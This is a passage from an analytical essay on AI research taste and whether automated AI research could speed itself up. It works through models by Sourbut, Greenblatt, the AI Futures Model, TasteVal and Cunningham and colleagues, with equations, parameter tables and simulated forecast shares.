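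Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also narrower than a limit on taste. They compare AI with people who have AI's help, and think there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people. A laboratory whose staff simply followed an AI's advice would count as people with AI's help, so it could make progress ten times as fast without contradicting them. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* puts more weight on limits outside AI systems, which AI can't remove by improving its own design. For research, scarce chips would be one such limit.

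One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay even supports the case for headroom. They argue that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little, citing the decades-long neglect of neural networks. If so, the field as a whole has been far from the limit of strategic taste. A researcher with much better judgment might have backed neural networks decades sooner, though they add that inadequate hardware also held the networks back.

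### Taste as a stock that loses value

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the role of exploration in AI research, made the earlier objection that taste comes from experiments and goes out of date. He models taste as a stock that needs constant renewal, like a company's machinery.

A simple equation expresses the idea:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sX - \delta T$$

Here *T* is a laboratory's taste, *X* is the number of experiments it observes per month, *s* is how much taste it gains from each, and *δ* is the share of its taste that goes out of date each month. *T* settles at *sX*/*δ*, where gains and losses balance. If a laboratory observes 100 experiments a month, gains 0.01 units of taste from each and loses a quarter of its taste every month, its taste settles at 4. If it then stopped running or reading about experiments, its taste would fall below 1 within five months.

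In this version, doubling the number of experiments doubles taste, and taste multiplies the value of each experiment. A laboratory short of chips would run fewer experiments and also learn less about how to choose them. An AI couldn't make up for this by thinking harder. Sourbut believes the returns to extra reasoning about experiment design fall steeply until new results arrive.

Rapid progress would also make taste go out of date faster. If the rate at which this happens, *δ*, rises in proportion to progress, and progress is taste times the number of experiments, taste settles at a level proportional to the square root of *s*, the amount learned from each experiment, regardless of the number of experiments. A laboratory would then have to learn four times as much from each experiment to double its taste, and a hundred times as much to increase it tenfold.

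These equations simplify real research, and the result depends on how far taste carries over from one problem to the next. If general habits of good research matter most, a stock of taste loses value slowly and AI could accumulate a great deal of it. Sourbut says it's unclear where the ceiling is, but he expects AI systems to have real advantages in building up taste, because copies can share everything they observe and together see far more experiments than any person could in a lifetime.

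### Training on tens of thousands of experiments

In his reply to Kokotajlo, Greenblatt proposes training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large. People would find such training very hard, because a researcher whose team does one small training run a week would see only about a thousand in 20 years. An AI could learn from every team's records, and each result would show fairly clearly whether its prediction was right.

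The AI would then use its predictions to choose experiments by their *value of information*, meaning how much the result is likely to improve later decisions. If it gives a yes-or-no experiment a 50% chance of success, the result carries one bit of information. At 95% the expected information falls to 0.29 bits, and at 99% to 0.08 bits. A laboratory could skip most experiments with 99% predictions and use the compute for those where the AI is unsure and the answer matters. Unpredictable results would then be less of an obstacle, because the AI would only have to identify which results it can't predict.

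Wen and colleagues did a small version of this step when they trained GPT-4.1 on published results. Their success supports Greenblatt's view that the training itself may not be very hard, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would rise with more data. Greenblatt says he has no strong view on how much an improvement in taste would add to the returns on AI research.

Generating training data from small experiments would take little compute. If each of 50,000 experiments takes 10 hours on an H100, they take 500,000 H100-hours in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that a leading company will have the equivalent of 10 million H100s in 2027, so these experiments would use about three minutes of its total compute. But an experiment that occupies 10,000 H100s for a month takes about 7 million H100-hours, and ten thousand such experiments would use all of the company's compute for about ten months.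 The AI would therefore have to learn mostly from small experiments and extrapolate to large ones, where a bad choice wastes the most compute.

Greenblatt's proposal fits within Sourbut's model. It raises the number of experiments an AI learns from, and perhaps how much it learns from each, but the AI would still need new results as the field advanced. Greenblatt and Sourbut disagree mainly about how much the AI's research taste could improve before the need for new results slows the improvement.

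### Is AI research more like chess or elections?

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest human chess players ever, could study for billions of years and still not match the best chess programs. A chess program can play a practice game in seconds, the rules never change, and the result is clear, so an AI can learn from millions of games, including ones no person would have thought to play. Elections are at the other extreme because they are rare, each one differs from the last, and chance events can decide them. Practice therefore can't make an AI's election forecasts near-perfect.

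Small AI experiments are like chess in that a laboratory can run them entirely on computers, repeat them with one thing changed, and score them with a program. An AI could practise on more of them than any human researcher ever will, and it can measure and average out the noise between repeated runs. If AI taste goes far beyond the human level anywhere, it will probably be in tactical taste on problems like these, which have a clear score.

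Decisions about a laboratory's whole direction are closer to elections than to chess. There are few past examples, nobody runs the alternatives, and the methods and hardware have changed by the time the result arrives. An AI might still make these decisions better than people, since the field's long neglect of neural networks suggests that people don't make them especially well. But it would get little practice, so a tenfold advantage in strategic taste, let alone a thousandfold one, is much harder to justify. An AI that was superb at small experiments could still make these decisions more like chess by finding small tests that predict results at full scale.

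## Could improving taste alone make AI progress speed itself up?

An AI system with better research taste finds better algorithms. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, which probably has even better taste. But the easy improvements run out first, so each gain takes more research than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, progress speeds up even when a laboratory gets no more chips and its coding gets no better.

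Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues call this a *taste-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI has taken over AI research, and better taste alone makes each doubling of the research speedup from AI take less time than the one before.

### The condition

Let *S* be the efficiency of a laboratory's software and *T* the taste of its AI researchers. Suppose that the growth rate of *S*, written *g*, rises in proportion to taste and falls as *S* increases:

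$$g = k\,T\,S^{-b}$$

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant *k* covers chips and coding, which don't change here. Taste grows as a power of efficiency, *T* ∝ *S*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is an exponent and not time. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$g \propto S^{\,t-b}$$

If *t* is greater than *b*, growth speeds up as software improves. If *t* is smaller, growth slows, and if they are equal, it continues at a constant rate.

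If *b* = 0.4 and researchers' taste stays the same, each doubling of efficiency slows its growth to 0.76 times the previous rate (2<sup>−0.4</sup>). With *t* = 0.5, taste rises by a factor of 1.41 over the same doubling, so efficiency instead grows 1.07 times as fast as before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second then takes about 11.2 months. With *t* = 0.3, taste rises by a factor of only 1.23, and the second doubling takes about 12.9 months.

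These small differences compound. Ten doublings would take 10 years at a constant pace, but about 7.5 years in the accelerating case and 14 in the slowing one. Twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, would take 11 years if progress accelerates and 42 if it slows.

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 15 years, which is why people call it a singularity. A real laboratory would reach some limit on software or taste long before that. A taste-only singularity can also be slow, since in this example the doubling time has only halved after ten doublings.

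### How the AI Futures Model uses it

The AI Futures Model contains the same two relationships. In Lifland's median settings, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find is 0.315, and taste rises by 0.248 doublings per doubling of effective compute. When training compute is fixed, effective compute rises only through software efficiency, so the taste slope corresponds to *t*. Since 0.248 is less than 0.315, the median case has no taste-only singularity.

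The model's documentation says that each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas the equation above gives only 5%. Both are right, because they count different doublings. The documentation counts doublings of AI's speedup to research, which in this case means doublings of taste. Taste doubles about once for every four doublings of efficiency, and four increases of 5% make about 20%. The documentation's formula for the length of each taste doubling relative to the last follows from the same equations:

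$$2^{\,b/t-1} = 2^{\,0.315/0.248-1} \approx 1.2$$

The condition leaves out much of what happens in the full simulation. Progress speeds up as the company gets more chips and its coding continues to improve a little, but slows as taste approaches a ceiling and improves less quickly. A simulated company can therefore fail the condition and still reach superintelligence fairly soon. With Lifland's settings, the median run takes five years to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence. His own median estimate is two years, partly because he expects AI to speed up chip design and production too, which the model doesn't cover.

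### How often simulations meet the condition

Forecasters are unsure of both exponents, so they run the model thousands of times with values drawn from the ranges they find plausible. With Lifland's December 2025 ranges, 38% of the runs had a taste-only singularity. In 17% of the runs, progress accelerated at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

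Lifland and his colleagues assumed that coding progress and taste progress are correlated, so simulations with fast progress in one tend to have fast progress in the other. Among the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 scenario, about twice the share among all runs.

Using Kokotajlo's August 2026 ranges, Jaffe and Sherburn found a taste-only singularity in 51% of 10,000 runs. This figure and the earlier 38% come from different people, so the rise doesn't measure what forecasters learned in those eight months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly for reasons related to coding agents. For example, he now thought that the length of coding task AI systems can handle was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

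Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden reached a similar result without modelling taste separately. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), they combined everything AI contributes to research into one quantity, cognitive labour. They estimated a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. Their key parameter corresponds to *t*/*b*, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long.

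All three shares are close to 50%. They mostly reflect how unsure the forecasters are about their inputs, and would change if the forecasters changed their guesses.

### Why a small change in the taste slope matters

A steeper taste slope leads to superhuman taste sooner for two reasons. Each doubling of taste requires fewer doublings of software efficiency, and those doublings happen faster because taste has improved more by then.

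The table shows the combined effect, using Lifland's 0.315 for *b* and assuming that software efficiency initially grows fast enough to double in a month. The last column gives the time until taste has increased sixteenfold, slightly more than the gap between the best human and a superintelligent AI researcher.

| Taste slope | Efficiency doublings needed | Each taste doubling, compared with the last | Months to sixteenfold taste |
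|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 1.49 times as long | 49 |
| 0.248 (Lifland's median) | 16 | 1.21 times | 24 |
| 0.315 | 13 | The same | 13 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 0.86 times | 8 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 0.77 times | 5 |

Doubling the slope from 0.248 to 0.5 makes the same progress happen almost five times as fast. Slopes just above and just below the 0.315 threshold lead to nearly the same forecast for the first few years, although only the run above it counts as a singularity. The steepness of the slope therefore matters more than the share of runs that cross the threshold.

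The slope depends partly on how much human researchers differ, because Lifland's team converted standard deviations into taste using their figure of 3.7 for the ratio of the best researcher in a thousand to the median. A ratio of 2.5 fits the evidence from scientific careers somewhat better. With that ratio, the same rise in standard deviations gives a slope of 0.17, and each doubling of taste takes about 1.8 times as long as the last. The ratio would have to be about 5.3 for the median case to become a singularity.

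### What happens with TasteVal's rate

TasteVal avoids this conversion because it measures AI systems' taste directly as a multiple of experiment compute. To use the results in forecasts, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 points before that.

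In Kokotajlo's settings, taste doubles about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with 4.6 and ran the model again.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Runs with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

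The median date moves from 2030.5 to 2028.9, a year and a half earlier, because of one number from one benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts" and state what has to be true for them to hold:

- Taste in a leading company's research improves as fast per ECI point as it does on TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks.
- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
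- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The third assumption is the hardest to believe, since feedback on the choice of problems is much slower. If overall taste is the geometric mean of tactical and strategic taste, and strategic taste still doubles every 15.7 points, as before, then overall taste would double about every 7 points, which is close to what Kokotajlo had already assumed.

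The second assumption requires a long extrapolation. The eightfold rise in the compute multiplier from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 is only three doublings. A superintelligent AI researcher is nearly four doublings further on, by the earlier rough conversion to the human scale, so the new rate would have to last longer than it has so far. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

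The rate is also statistically uncertain. TasteVal's results favour a steeper slope than Kokotajlo's 8 points per doubling, but their 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes his figure.

Another difficulty is that TasteVal's multiplier measures savings in compute, not gains in research effort. In the AI Futures Model, doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling compute raises it by at most 57%. If better taste helped only as much as extra compute, TasteVal's rate would mean that research effort doubles about every 7 points instead of every 4.6.

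But TasteVal measures time saved on one chip, and saving time may be worth more than adding chips, which would justify using the 4.6 directly. The right figure for a laboratory is probably between the two, since its researchers use better taste both to finish lines of research sooner and to run more of them at once.

Some of the possible errors would make the forecast too slow. AI companies may not have trained their models specifically for experimental taste yet, and improvement could speed up if they do. Jaffe and Sherburn also think taste is probably growing faster when many experiments run in parallel, as they do at large companies, than on TasteVal.

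### An economic model without taste

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists approach the question without estimating anyone's taste. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they ask when AI capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

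This condition is *t* > *b* in another form. The return to research is 1/*b*, and the other two numbers multiply to *t*, which now covers everything AI contributes to research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the supply of chips. If research inputs have to triple for efficiency to triple, the return is 1. (Lifland's *b* of 0.315 would imply a return of about 3. One reason for the difference is that his model discounts extra chips and extra coders before counting them as research effort.)

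They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. Each doubling of compute or efficiency has added about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, each further doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort of the last. An AI that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore at least double research effort to sustain the loop. This is 0.154 per ECI point, or roughly 15% more research for each point.

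For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect properly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 0.09 per point, well below the threshold.

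They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's work, while much research spending goes on chips. If salaries make up a third of the cost, fourfold productivity adds only about 0.03 per point to research as a whole.

Two other considerations, however, make it more plausible that AI progress could speed itself up. First, the estimate is an average, and AI's help with research has probably grown faster recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the rate over those nine would have been right at the threshold. Second, the return to research is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If inputs still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.07, below their estimate of 0.09.

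But inputs have probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the current evidence points only weakly against self-sustaining acceleration.

### Adding taste to the economic model

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work. In their model, a more capable AI speeds up research by doing more research work with each unit of compute it runs on. Jaffe and Sherburn extend the model by adding research taste, so a more capable AI also learns more from each unit of experiment compute.

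A doubling every 4.6 points is a growth rate of 0.151 per point. This falls just short of the threshold of 0.154, and it counts only for the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. The condition becomes

$$\gamma \times \text{share spent on AI researchers} + 0.151 \times \text{share spent on AI-run experiments} > 0.154$$

Here γ is the return to the quality of AI researchers, or how much more work they do with the same compute when they score one point higher. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies of other tasks.

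Spending on human researchers appears in neither term, so the result depends on their share of the budget. The table assumes that the rest is split equally between AI researchers and experiments, and that AI directs all the experiments.

| Share of spending on human researchers | γ needed without taste | γ needed with taste |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
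| A third | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Half | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Without taste, the loop would fail across the whole estimated range for γ, even in a fully automated laboratory. Adding taste would make it succeed across almost the whole range if none of the budget were spent on people, but nowhere in the range if a third of the budget still were. In the middle of the range, the loop would succeed only if less than about 18% of the budget were spent on people.

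Changing how the budget is divided matters little in a fully automated laboratory, where Jaffe and Sherburn find that a γ of about 0.21 is enough to sustain the loop under almost any split. It matters more when the laboratory still employs people. If a third of spending goes to people and more than about 30% to experiments, the loop can't sustain itself anywhere in the range.

A leading company in 2026 is far from meeting these conditions. In a 2024 estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, and about 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Much of the taste term doesn't yet apply either, because people still choose the research directions at OpenAI.

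Adding the two terms could also count some of the benefit twice. A more capable AI researcher is presumably worth more partly because it has better judgment, so γ may already include some taste. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, 8.8 points per doubling, the taste term falls from 0.151 to 0.08. A fully automated laboratory with an even split would then need a γ of 0.23.

### Could the acceleration stop early?

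Both models represent software efficiency as a single quantity, but a lab improves many algorithms at once, and AI may have good taste for only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could make the acceleration brief rather than self-sustaining.

Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and it can never exceed 2. Progress stalls unless AI also gets better at improving the other process.

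They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. TasteVal's tasks differ from open-ended research in the same way. They also think AI agents might make rapid progress on benchmarks while remaining weak at "vision" or "taste". Measured algorithmic progress could then accelerate sharply before AI agents develop the taste needed for major breakthroughs.

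A more basic objection applies to any loop that runs without more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough training compute to use it. If training compute were fixed, capabilities would then eventually stop improving, however good the AI's taste became.

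The pattern is less extreme in practice, since some improvements also help small models. Companies were also building larger and larger models during this period, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. An AI with excellent taste and a fixed supply of chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many of those exist.
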